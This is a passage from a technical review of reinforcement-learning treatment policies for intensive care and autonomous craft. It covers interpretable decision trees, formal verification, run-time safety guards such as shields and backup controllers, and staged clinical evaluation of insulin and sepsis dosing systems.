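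The tree's thresholds are more informative, and a clinician would never have seen them in a neural network. A version four questions deep splits patients at carbon dioxide levels of 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg, whereas a normal level is about 35 to 45. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians use very different ranges, although they found the thresholds for oxygenation and airway pressure closer to bedside practice.

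#### Low blood pressure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, limit the policy to situations in which clinicians disagree. They searched 102,844 time points in intensive care records for groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently, and found 19 such groups. In each group, the policy chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Elsewhere it follows usual practice. The policy is also easier to evaluate because it seldom departs from what doctors did, with an effective sample size between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

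The researchers used three different rewards to produce three policies, and with only 19 groups, clinicians could inspect all the advice. One group had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring results. Doctors tended to give this group vasopressors, while two of the three policies advised no treatment, which seemed reasonable. In two other groups, the policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of treatment, and the researchers wanted to investigate this further.

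The two groups with the most severe low blood pressure raised the greatest concern, because two of the three policies recommended no treatment for them. The researchers suggest that treatment made little difference for these patients. Confounding by severity could produce the same advice, as in the sepsis policies that favoured minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians cannot tell from the table of groups which explanation is right, but they can see which groups to examine.

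#### Copying clinicians instead of a network

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and colleagues (2025) fit a decision tree to clinicians' choices. In each leaf, the policy can recommend the most common treatment, choose among the k most common in proportion to their use, or pick the one of those k with the best average outcome. If clinicians in a leaf choose treatment A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then under the second option with k = 2, the policy chooses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. A larger k brings this policy closer to current practice and leaves more data for evaluating it.

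The researchers tested the method on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. On average, their policies had higher estimated values than current practice, while the estimates for offline RL policies varied too much to be very useful. The method cannot discover a treatment that doctors rarely use. Choosing treatments by average outcome can also be confounded by differences in severity among patients in the same leaf.

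### Explaining single decisions

Some methods explain one decision at a time and leave the network as it is. SHAP, a common one, takes the difference between the network's output for one patient and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. If the network's average vasopressor dose is 0.10 and its dose for this patient is 0.18, SHAP might divide the 0.08 difference into 0.05 for low blood pressure, 0.04 for high lactate and −0.01 for age.

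*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applies SHAP to its steroid policy and to the clinicians' behaviour. Gender, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate were important for both. The researchers treat these results as a description of the policy, not as evidence of what steroids do. An auditor might still ask why gender has so much influence on a steroid dose. Auditors also often need the threshold at which the dose would change, which SHAP cannot give.

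Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, measured the influence of each input across a whole policy. He trained a network on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark and calculated its survival rate exactly, at 87.5%. No policy can do better on this benchmark, and the worst possible policy gives 63.3%. He then removed each of the 47 inputs in turn and recalculated survival. The fluid dose over the previous four hours mattered most. He also shuffled the values of one input at a time, and the same input ranked first in 93.4% of states.

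Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose and depends little on the patient's condition. The benchmark's design may also contribute to this reliance on the last dose. It has only 716 patient states, and Gross trained the network to reproduce the best actions in them, so the previous dose may just be a convenient way to tell the states apart. In either case, the policy could fail on real patients who do not match one of the 716 states, and its perfect benchmark score would not reveal this.

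Language models can produce explanations that are easier to read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first extracts a tree from the policy and bases the explanation on it, so the explanation can be wrong wherever the tree and the network differ. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trained language models to imitate an insulin network and give a reason with each dose. The better model reportedly kept simulated adults' glucose in range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the network. These figures need caution because the paper describes its results as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics". If they are right, the model's doses differ from the network's often enough to produce better results, so its reasons cannot reliably explain the network's decisions. Extreme glucose readings were also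 more common with the model than with a conventional controller that received information about meals (1.60% against 0.35%). Sarkar does not treat the explanations as evidence of safety and applies fixed limits to every dose.

### Audit the copy or use the rule?

Once a readable rule exists, the operator can use it to audit the network, or can put the rule itself into service.

Keeping the network preserves its performance, which is important for the highly sensitive warfarin patients, but the audit then applies to a copy. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in testing. A program that checks every possible case then found that the paddle could miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case correctly. An auditor who relied on the tree would have blamed the network for a fault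 it didn't have, and the network may have faults that the tree lacks. The auditor therefore has to confirm every suspected fault by running the network on the same state. The tree might also give a different answer from the network when investigators try to reproduce a decision after an incident, so they need the recorded inputs and the exact versions of the network and the data-processing software.

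If the readable rule is deployed, the auditor examines the policy that actually makes the decisions. The rule is also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the Pong decision tree, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

The operator gives up precision, especially in unusual cases. In the abort example with a 10-minute rescue, the belief threshold is 0.53 with 30 minutes left and 0.25 with 60. Suppose a short tree uses 0.37 for both. With 60 minutes left and a belief of 0.30, it continues instead of aborting, at an added cost of 0.20. With 30 minutes left and a belief of 0.45, it aborts instead of continuing, at an added cost of 0.15. A table of thresholds for every few minutes would be more accurate and just as easy to read, so a tree is not necessarily the best format for an audit.

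Published audits of learned abort policies are hard to find. A related example is *Fault Tolerant Dynamic Task Assignment for UAV-based Search Teams* (2024), which lists the conditions behind each choice in the optimal policy for a team of search drones. A drone with no fault prefers a goal it can reach, and a drone goes for service as soon as any fault appears. The researchers found these choices sensible. They obtained the policy by solving an MDP rather than extracting it from a deep RL network. Because the rule is readable, an auditor can easily ask why a drone with a fault should not finish a mission that is nearly over. The answer could lie in the costs assigned in that particular model.

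The choice between the network and a readable rule should depend on how much better the network performs and for which patients. The learned warfarin policy of Petch and colleagues did about as well as a simple rule written by experts, which leaves little reason to accept a policy that nobody can read. The three-line rule loses performance mainly in sensitive patients, so a separate table for them might recover much of the loss. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reported no general method for making deep RL policies both interpretable and high-performing, so developers have to measure the loss for each policy.

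A readable rule can also be wrong if it comes from records with hidden confounding or from a badly chosen reward, and even a short tree can fit noise. Zhang, Han and colleagues fitted a tree two questions deep to choose between norepinephrine alone and norepinephrine with vasopressin or epinephrine. They fitted the tree on some patients and estimated its value on others, which guards against noise, but some of the underlying pattern did not appear in a second database. Adding epinephrine was associated with a 9.7-point reduction in mortality in the first database and a 0.7-point increase in the second, with a very wide interval. The researchers present the tree as a summary of their estimates, not as a rule for treating patients.

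Doctors may trust a tree like this because it looks much like a clinical guideline, but it needs the same off-policy evaluation and simulator tests as a network. The auditor should also refit it on random resamples of the data. If the first question or its threshold keeps changing, the rule is too unstable to use, even if each version looks sensible.

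## Proving limits and overriding unsafe actions

A policy that is easy to read can still recommend a dangerous dose. To prevent this, engineers can prove before use that the policy stays within certain limits, or add a run-time guard, a separate and simpler component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Either way, they first need an exact definition of what is unsafe.

### Writing hazards as tests

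A computer can check a safety statement only if it specifies the measurement, the threshold and the action, so "Do not leave low blood pressure untreated" is too vague. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, wrote four checkable statements for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier. They drew on expert opinion and the literature to cover underdosing and overdosing of each drug, then counted how often clinicians' decisions matched the statements at 984,269 points in the MIMIC-III records.

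| Unsafe action | Situation | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Mean pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Mean pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
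| More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | Mean pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The researchers report that clinicians took one of these actions 21,489 times in total, but the rows add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions match two statements. The original AI Clinician would have taken one 20,079 times, about 7% less often. Its advantage was statistically significant for every statement except the third, but the test treats each decision as independent, even though many come from the same patient.

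Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe action, on a scale where survival scores 100 and death scores −100. The new policy still recommended unsafe actions 18,929 times, 12% less often than clinicians took them. As with any penalty inside the reward, a large enough estimated gain in survival could outweigh it. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is implausible, so these estimates are not evidence that the safer policy is also effective.

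The definitions are also open to dispute. When more than half of clinicians' decisions in a situation count as unsafe, either care was poor or the definition includes acceptable decisions. Festor and colleagues found that patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. The data also probably still included some dying patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges a similar objection to its own unsafe scenarios. Nobody knows the correct treatment for every patient with sepsis, and an unusual dose may suit some patients. An assessor can make a definition more convincing by adding conditions, such as a minimum duration of low blood pressure, and by repeating the count at several thresholds, as Festor and colleagues did for blood pressure.

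For a drone, a statement might be that it must never continue its mission without enough energy to fly home plus a reserve. Statements can also cover equipment failure. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that if a spacecraft loses its thrusters near another craft, its natural motion must not cause a collision.

### Calculating the risk over a whole stay

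Each of the four sepsis statements covers a single decision. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a policy is to lead to a bad state at any point in a hospital stay or flight. An MDP lists several actions for each state, but a fixed policy always takes the same one in a given state. Keeping only those actions turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has one set of probabilities for moving between states. Solving a system of equations, one per state, then gives the probability of ever reaching the bad state.

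In an invented example, a stable patient has a 20% chance of leaving intensive care at each step, a 10% chance of developing low blood pressure and a 70% chance of staying stable. With the treatment the policy recommends, a patient with low pressure has a 60% chance of becoming stable, a 30% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance of dying. Let S and L be the probabilities of eventual death for a stable patient and for one with low pressure:

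S = 0.7S + 0.1L

L = 0.6S + 0.3L + 0.1

The solution is 6.7% for S and 20% for L. The calculation adds no sampling error, but any error in the probabilities carries over to the result. If the chance of dying at each step with low pressure is really 15%, and the chance of staying at low pressure is 25%, S rises to 9.1%. These probabilities may be estimated from very few patients. One death among 12 patients gives an estimate of 8%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 38%.

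Gross applied this method to his sepsis policy using a tool called COOL-MC. The model has 717 states, made up of the benchmark's 716 patient states and a starting state that assigns patients to them in the proportions seen at admission. COOL-MC builds only the part of a model that the policy can reach, which helps when the whole model is too large to check. Here the trained policy could reach all 717 states, but the model had 35,045 transitions under that policy, compared with 112,821 when all 25 actions were available.

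Gross labelled the states by their typical measurements. "Severe organ failure", for example, means a SOFA score in the top quarter. With these labels, he could ask about the course of an illness as well as how it ended.

| Question | Answer in the model |
|---|---|
| Survival without ever reaching severe organ failure, best possible policy | 46.7% |
| The same, worst possible policy | 29.9% |
| Lowest possible chance of ever having low blood pressure | 52.7% |
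| Chance that the trained policy gives the maximum fluid without a vasopressor at some point | 54.1% |
| Chance that it gives the maximum of both at some point | 10.3% |
| Chance that a patient survives without receiving either drug under the trained policy | 21.6% |

Gross describes low blood pressure as unavoidable in the model, but part of that 52.7% must be patients who already have it on arrival. The trained policy's perfect score on the benchmark shows little more than that it copied the model's best actions. During further training, whenever the policy chose a worse action, Gross replaced it with one of the best.

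Gross also suggests using the method to find the probability that a policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, a failure close to the one in the first hazard statement. He doesn't report this probability, although an auditor would learn more about safety from it than from the overall survival rate.

All these results are proofs about a model built from hospital records, not predictions for real patients. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and each state merges many different patients. The transition probabilities reflect what happened after doctors chose a treatment, so they can contain the same confounding by severity that biases off-policy evaluation. The benchmark's developers warn against using it to guide medical practice. Abort models usually have fewer states, so they are easier to check, but proofs about them depend on the assumed failure rates.

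### Proving properties of the network

Gross's calculation uses the network's action at 716 typical patients. A real patient's measurements fall between theirs, where the network's action might differ. Direct verification instead proves a statement for every input in a range.

A tiny network shows how. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let G be a patient's glucose in mg/dL, and let a network with two ReLUs calculate the change in insulin rate, in units per hour:

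change = max(0, 0.02 × (G − 120)) − max(0, 0.05 × (90 − G))

For any reading from 40 to 70, the first term is zero and the second is between 1 and 2.5. The network therefore lowers the rate by at least 1 unit an hour at every reading in the range, including those no one tested. A failed proof can also produce a specific input that breaks the rule. A check that the dose never rises with the INR would have found the fault in the warfarin policy that increased the dose at an INR of 5.05.

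Larger networks are difficult to verify because each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to avoid checking most of them by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it goes. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary.

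The main test of Reluplex used neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Reluplex verified safety properties of a network used as the prototype's controller. One such property might be that the network never outputs "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

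Such a proof covers the network's advice at a single moment, but avoiding a collision depends on the sequence of advice. The network might advise a left turn and, a second later, a right turn. Each piece of advice satisfies the property, yet the aircraft flies almost straight on. The advice can also come too late. Suppose the proof guarantees that the network advises a turn whenever the other aircraft is within 2 km. If the two are closing at 200 metres per second, they have ten seconds left, and they could still collide if a turn takes 12 seconds to create enough distance. The proof also assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly and that the aircraft follows the advice.

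To prove something about the whole flight, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft moves. Hobbs and colleagues describe such a proof for a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. It shows that from any starting point in a bounded region, the spacecraft eventually docks and never hits its target too fast. They consider this state of the art but say it also shows the limits of current methods, since the network had few inputs and actions and the motion was fairly simple. An intensive care policy with dozens of inputs and no exact equations for the patient is well beyond those limits.

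### Guards that act during use

A run-time guard checks every action the network chooses before it takes effect. Engineers therefore do not need to prove anything about the network, and only the guard has to be simple enough to verify.

#### Action masks

Action masks, like the one for the drone with several reconnaissance tasks, rule out actions before the policy chooses. *A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a simulated probe orbiting Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Every minute, the probe observes a target, sends data to Earth or waits. The software checks each action against conditions such as energy, storage and line of sight, and sets the probability of any action that fails to zero. If three actions have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and the first one fails, the other two rise to 73%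 and 27%.

The masked policies never chose a forbidden action. Li and colleagues point out that this follows from the design and is not evidence of safety in operation, because the check could rely on a wrong model of the probe or a faulty reading. When every action, including waiting, fails the energy and storage check, the mask still allows the probe to wait.

#### Shields

A shield checks each action the policy chooses, allowing safe ones and replacing unsafe ones. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) tests shields on a simulated satellite that photographs the Earth. Every three minutes, the policy chooses to charge the battery, slow the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the satellite) or take images in one of two ways. The battery must stay at or above 20% charge, and the wheels at or below 80% of their maximum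 speed.

The researchers first built a simplified model with 100 states, based on rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge. They simulated every action 10,000 times from each state to estimate what would happen next, then used the model to design three shields:

- The one-step shield accepts an action if the chance of breaking a limit at the next step is below 5%.
- The two-step shield also counts a state as unsafe if it offers no safe action, which keeps the satellite out of dead ends.
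- The third shield calculates the lowest risk achievable after each action over a longer period, and accepts the action if that risk is below 5%.

A stricter traditional design, which allows no risk at all, never accepted any action in this model.

The satellite had to take five images in alternating modes within 90 actions. The table shows results for the one-step shield, with 1,000 simulated runs per row. The other two shields performed similarly.

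| Training | Shield in use | Task completed | Limit broken | Satellite lost | Actions replaced per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task and safety limits | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
| Task only | Added after training | 79.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 13.6 |
| Task and safety limits | Added after training | 85.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Task only, with shield | Yes | 64.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 44.0 |
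| Task and safety limits, with shield | Yes | 74.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 48.6 |

No satellite was lost in any run with a shield, which for each row is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Much of the improvement came from including the safety limits in training, which cut losses from 10.9% to 1.4% even without a shield. An earlier reward formula that gave nothing for intermediate steps led to losses in 38.9% of runs.

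The guarantee is weaker than these results, because a 5% risk at each step would allow a 99% chance of breaking a limit at least once in 90 steps. Reed and colleagues think the simplified model overstates the danger, which would explain why the shields did so much better than guaranteed. They also note that the guarantee holds only for this model, whose probabilities come from a simulator.

#### Backup controllers

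The third type of guard monitors the policy and hands control to a simple backup when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe two versions. The first predicts where the proposed action will lead and switches to a verified backup controller if the system would leave the safe region. The second makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the system inside that region, so the mission can usually continue.

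Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, used the second version for a spacecraft that inspects another at close range. One rule is that the craft must always be able to stop before a collision, which limits its approach speed to √(2ad), where a is its maximum deceleration and d is the gap. A 12 kg craft with a thrust of 1 newton can decelerate at 0.083 metres per second squared, so it may approach at up to 2.9 metres per second when the gap is 50 metres and 1.3 metres per second when it is 10 metres. The network and the fastest form of the guard together took less than 20 milliseconds on processors suitable for space, so computing time need not rule out such a guard.

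For mission abort, the backup could be an ordinary return-to-base program. In an invented example, a drone's battery is at 40% and drops by one percentage point a minute. Flying home would take 12 percentage points now, plus another half a point for each further minute outbound, and the operator wants 10% in reserve. The monitor allows the mission to continue for 12 minutes, when the battery is at 28%, enough for the 18 points needed to return and the 10% reserve. The drone then turns back, whatever the learned policy recommends. If a headwind raises the energy for the return by half, to 27 points, the drone still gets home with 1% left.

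#### A guard for insulin

A dosing guard can work in the same way. These limits illustrate the method and are not clinical advice. The guard stops the infusion if glucose is below 70 mg/dL, allows no increase if it is below 100, and otherwise limits any increase to 1 unit per hour at each hourly check. The patient starts on 3 units per hour.

| Hour | Glucose (mg/dL) | Rate the policy proposes | Rate after the guard | Reason |
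|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 6 | 4 | Increase limited to 1 |
| 1 | 150 | 5 | 5 | Within limits |
| 2 | 95 | 5.5 | 5 | No increase below 100 |
| 3 | 66 | 5 | 0 | Stop below 70 |

The limit has to apply only to increases. If it also applied to decreases, reducing the rate from 5 to zero would take five hourly checks.

Even so, this guard acts too late. Glucose fell by 55 between hours 1 and 2, and another fall of that size would take it to 40. A better guard would project the trend to the next reading and stop the infusion at hour 2. It would also have to allow for insulin already in the body, which keeps working for a while after the pump stops. The spacecraft rule also acts early, limiting speed while there is still room to stop.

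### What a guard costs

A guard can block an action the patient needs. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain and narrowed arteries, whose doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure above normal. A guard based on the second hazard statement could block that treatment. Limits on how fast a dose can change can also cause harm. If a patient in shock needs norepinephrine raised from 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a guard that allows one increase of 0.1 each hour would delay the full dose by two hours.

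When dangerous recommendations are rare, most of the recommendations that even an accurate guard blocks will be sound. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, a guard that blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest will stop 9 dangerous recommendations and about 50 sound ones, so roughly 85% of its interventions will be mistakes. Clinicians therefore need a way to override the guard, and the hospital should review the reasons they give.

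Training with a guard can also make the policy worse. In Reed and colleagues' study, the one-step shield replaced about half the actions of the policies trained with it, even in successful runs, and these policies completed the task less often than policies that got the shield after training. Training did little to teach them safe actions because the shield supplied those actions without a penalty. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same dependence in their spacecraft and say that the reward should discourage it, for instance by penalizing each intervention. In Li and colleagues' study, two policies trained with a mask would have chosen forbidden actions 10.7% and 12.3% of the time without it, compared with 5.2% and 7.8% for two policies trained without one.

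This dependence matters when the guard fails. If a guard misses 1% of unsafe actions, one gets through in every 2,500 decisions when the policy proposes them 4% of the time, and one in every 200 when it proposes them half the time. The policy and the guard are also likely to fail together if they use the same sensor. A glucose sensor that reads 40 too high would show 106 instead of 66, and the insulin guard would then allow an increase. An assessor should ask for the policy's simulator results with the guard switched off, and for the number of interventions per patient or flight. Reed and colleagues got the best combination of task success, safety and few interventions by including the safety limits in training and adding the shield afterwards.

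A backup controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. A satellite can enter a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the Sun to recharge its batteries and tries to contact the ground. A spacecraft near another can move to an orbit in which it circles the other without using fuel or risking a collision. Stopping insulin is safe for a short time, but some patients with diabetes become dangerously ill if they go without it for long, so the backup controller must also call for help.

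A patient in shock may have no safe state for the guard to fall back on. Stopping a vasopressor can make blood pressure collapse, while holding the dose steady can leave a worsening patient undertreated. The guard could return to the last dose a clinician approved and sound an alarm, but that protects the patient only if someone comes quickly. Similarly, once an aircraft low on energy has no landing site within reach, the backup can only choose the least dangerous place to come down. The guard has to intervene before then, even though this means aborting some missions that would have ended safely.

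## Testing a dosing policy with clinicians and patients

A guard can block some harmful doses, but it cannot show that patients do better with a policy than without it. Researchers have to test that in real care, though most of the studies Frost and colleagues reviewed went no further than testing on past records. Developers who continue usually test in several stages, and patients do not receive the policy's doses in the early stages.

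| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The policy runs on live data, but the staff giving care do not see its doses | Whether the software works on the ward, and how often its advice looks unsafe | Any effect on doctors or patients |
| Blinded comparison | Experts judge doses without knowing who or what chose them | Whether the doses look reasonable | Whether patients would do better |
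| Simulated bedside | Doctors treat a mannequin with the policy's advice on a screen | Whether doctors catch bad advice | How they behave on a busy ward |
| Feasibility trial | A few patients receive the doses under close supervision | Practical problems and common harms | Benefit over usual care, and rare harms |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients receive the policy's doses | The effect compared with usual care | Rare harms, and results in other hospitals |

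The evidence a policy needs also depends on how much it can do by itself. Zhao distinguishes between policies that generate hypotheses, support a clinician or control a device. A policy that controls a pump directly needs more testing than one that recommends doses for a doctor to check every morning.

### Silent runs

A silent run can reveal problems that are missed when a policy is tested on old records. Suppose a laboratory takes 70 minutes to report on a blood sample drawn at 08:00. The records may list the result under 08:00, so a policy trained on them can use it to choose a dose at 08:30, but on the ward the result would not arrive until 09:10. A silent run also reveals missing readings, wrong units and recommendations that break safety limits.

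Imperial College London planned a silent run, called XP1, of the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier. The registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, lists a target of 15 patients in two NHS trusts. Duty doctors would not see the recommendations, and researchers would compare them with the doses patients received. According to the university's protocol, the aim was to confirm that the software runs reliably in real time.

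According to the registry entry for the next stage, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, XP1 is complete, and the team showed off-duty intensive care doctors batches of patient data with names replaced by codes. The real-time test seems to have moved to XP2, which would run the software on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants including doctors and patients. In 2026, the registry listed XP2 as not yet enrolling, and neither stage appears to have published results.

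Fifteen patients are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects one patient in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 patients, while a fault that affects one in a hundred has a 14% chance.

A silent run also provides little evidence about what happens after the policy and the staff first disagree. If the policy recommends more insulin at 08:00 and the nurse does not increase the dose, the patient's glucose may still be high at 09:00, and the policy recommends another increase. The log then shows a series of increases that the policy might never have recommended if the patient had received the first one.

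Keeping the output hidden raises an ethical problem because the software may detect a danger that nobody on the ward has noticed. *Transforming sepsis management* explains that this complicates informed consent and equipoise, the requirement that researchers be unsure which group in a trial is better off. A protocol can reduce the problem by stating in advance when researchers must alert the staff.

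### Comparing doses with those of experts

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) present RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They developed and tested it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment, before trying it with patients.

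RL-DITR combines a policy with a patient model, a neural network that predicts the next glucose reading and the reward from a patient's history and a proposed dose. The policy trains on this model, as an abort policy trains in a simulator. It divides each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime, and plans a whole day ahead, keeping the ten most promising sequences of doses at each step. Training also penalises doses that differ from the doctors' own, which limits how far the policy moves into situations where the patient model has little data.

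The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test data and 2.28 in the external data. If the model predicts 6.0, an average error could mean the true reading is 8.1, or 3.9, which is the bottom of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. Such a model may show which doses work better on average, but it is poor at predicting whether a particular patient's glucose will fall too low.

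The published reward formula would give −1 at every glucose level, apparently because a bracket is misplaced. With the bracket in its usual place, the reward is 1 at about 112 mg/dL (6.2 mmol/L), falls to zero at the edges of the target range, and is −1 below 70 or above about 219 mg/dL. The formula therefore penalizes dangerously low glucose about as much as high glucose, as Frost and Harris's insulin reward does.

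In the internal test data, RL-DITR's doses differed from the treating doctors' by 1.10 units on average. Training penalised such differences, so the small gap mostly confirms that it worked. Wang and colleagues then ran a harder test with 226 insulin doses for 40 patients. Three specialists set a reference dose for each decision without knowing where the other doses came from.

| Source of the doses | Average difference from the specialists' dose |
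|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 units |
| Doctors with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Doctors with 8–20 years' experience | 0.95 units |

At another hospital, three experts compared RL-DITR's plans with those of the treating doctors in 40 cases, again without knowing which was which. They preferred RL-DITR's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. These percentages match 77 and 79 out of 120 judgements. The repeat shows the experts were consistent but adds no new patients.

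#### GLUCOSE and the limits of closeness

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used similar tests in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* for GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. GLUCOSE combines Conservative Q-learning with distributional RL, which learns the full range of possible rewards for each dose, not just the average. That could help with uncommon events such as low glucose.

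Two endocrinologists chose hourly doses for 20 patients, ten from the hospital that supplied the training data and ten from other hospitals. The researchers used the average of the two endocrinologists' doses as the reference.

| Source of the doses | Difference from reference, training hospital | Difference from reference, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Senior intensive care doctors | 0.82 units | 1.58 units |
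| Junior intensive care doctors | 1.15 units | 2.15 units |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 units | 2.28 units |
| Doses patients actually received | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |

GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the reference than the doses patients had received, but did not differ significantly from those of the other three groups. Two more senior doctors then rated all the plans without knowing their source, and scored GLUCOSE's at least as highly as the human plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

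None of this shows that patients would benefit, because the reference dose is the endocrinologists' opinion. They saw the full day's record, including later glucose readings and the insulin each patient had received. That helped them, but the later readings resulted from the insulin given. In the training hospital's test data, GLUCOSE and the treating clinicians disagreed most when glucose was about 142 mg/dL. The clinicians gave 5.9 units on average in those cases, while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. It is unclear from the records whether 5.9 units was too much or whether glucose was at 142 because the patient was getting that much insulin.

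An average difference can also hide the most dangerous dose. If the reference is 3 units an hour for ten hours, a policy that gives 4 units every hour has an average difference of 1 unit. A policy that gives 3 units an hour for nine hours and 12 units in the tenth has an average difference of only 0.9, so it scores better, although the 12-unit dose could cause severe hypoglycaemia. The measure also counts a unit too many and a unit too few as equally bad.

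Agreement between a policy and clinicians looks even better when dose differences are divided by the largest recorded dose. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) divides each difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's by the maximum recorded dose of that drug, then subtracts the average result from 1. If clinicians usually give 2 units and the maximum is 20, a policy that never gives the drug scores 0.90. The study used this score because it had no provably accurate way to predict the effects of other doses, and also to find the patients for whom the policy and the clinicians differed most.

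Both insulin studies also found that glucose control was best when patients' actual doses were near the recommended ones. As with warfarin, patients whose glucose is easy to control can produce this pattern even if the recommendations are poor. Desman and colleagues call for a silent run of GLUCOSE followed by a clinical trial.

### How doctors respond to safe and unsafe advice

If a doctor makes the final decision, a policy's bad advice harms a patient only when the doctor acts on it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors read about patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the measurements that most influenced it.

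Seeing the AI Clinician's dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour, compared with those of doctors who saw no advice. With the explanation added, the shift was 85 mL. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 mL, which was not statistically significant. Prescriptions also varied more from doctor to doctor when the advice was above the usual dose, and less when it was below.

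The system influenced the doctors, although they did not much want to use one. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55, and senior doctors at 2.16. The experiment cannot show whether the doctors' new doses were better, because there is no agreed right dose for sepsis.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* later tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. Each of 38 doctors assessed six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the experiment tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician. Each doctor received safe advice in four cases and advice to give an extreme over- or underdose in the other two. After seeing the advice, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine that was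 about to give the dose automatically.

| Response | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average shift in fluid dose | 80 mL/h | 40 mL/h |
| Average shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

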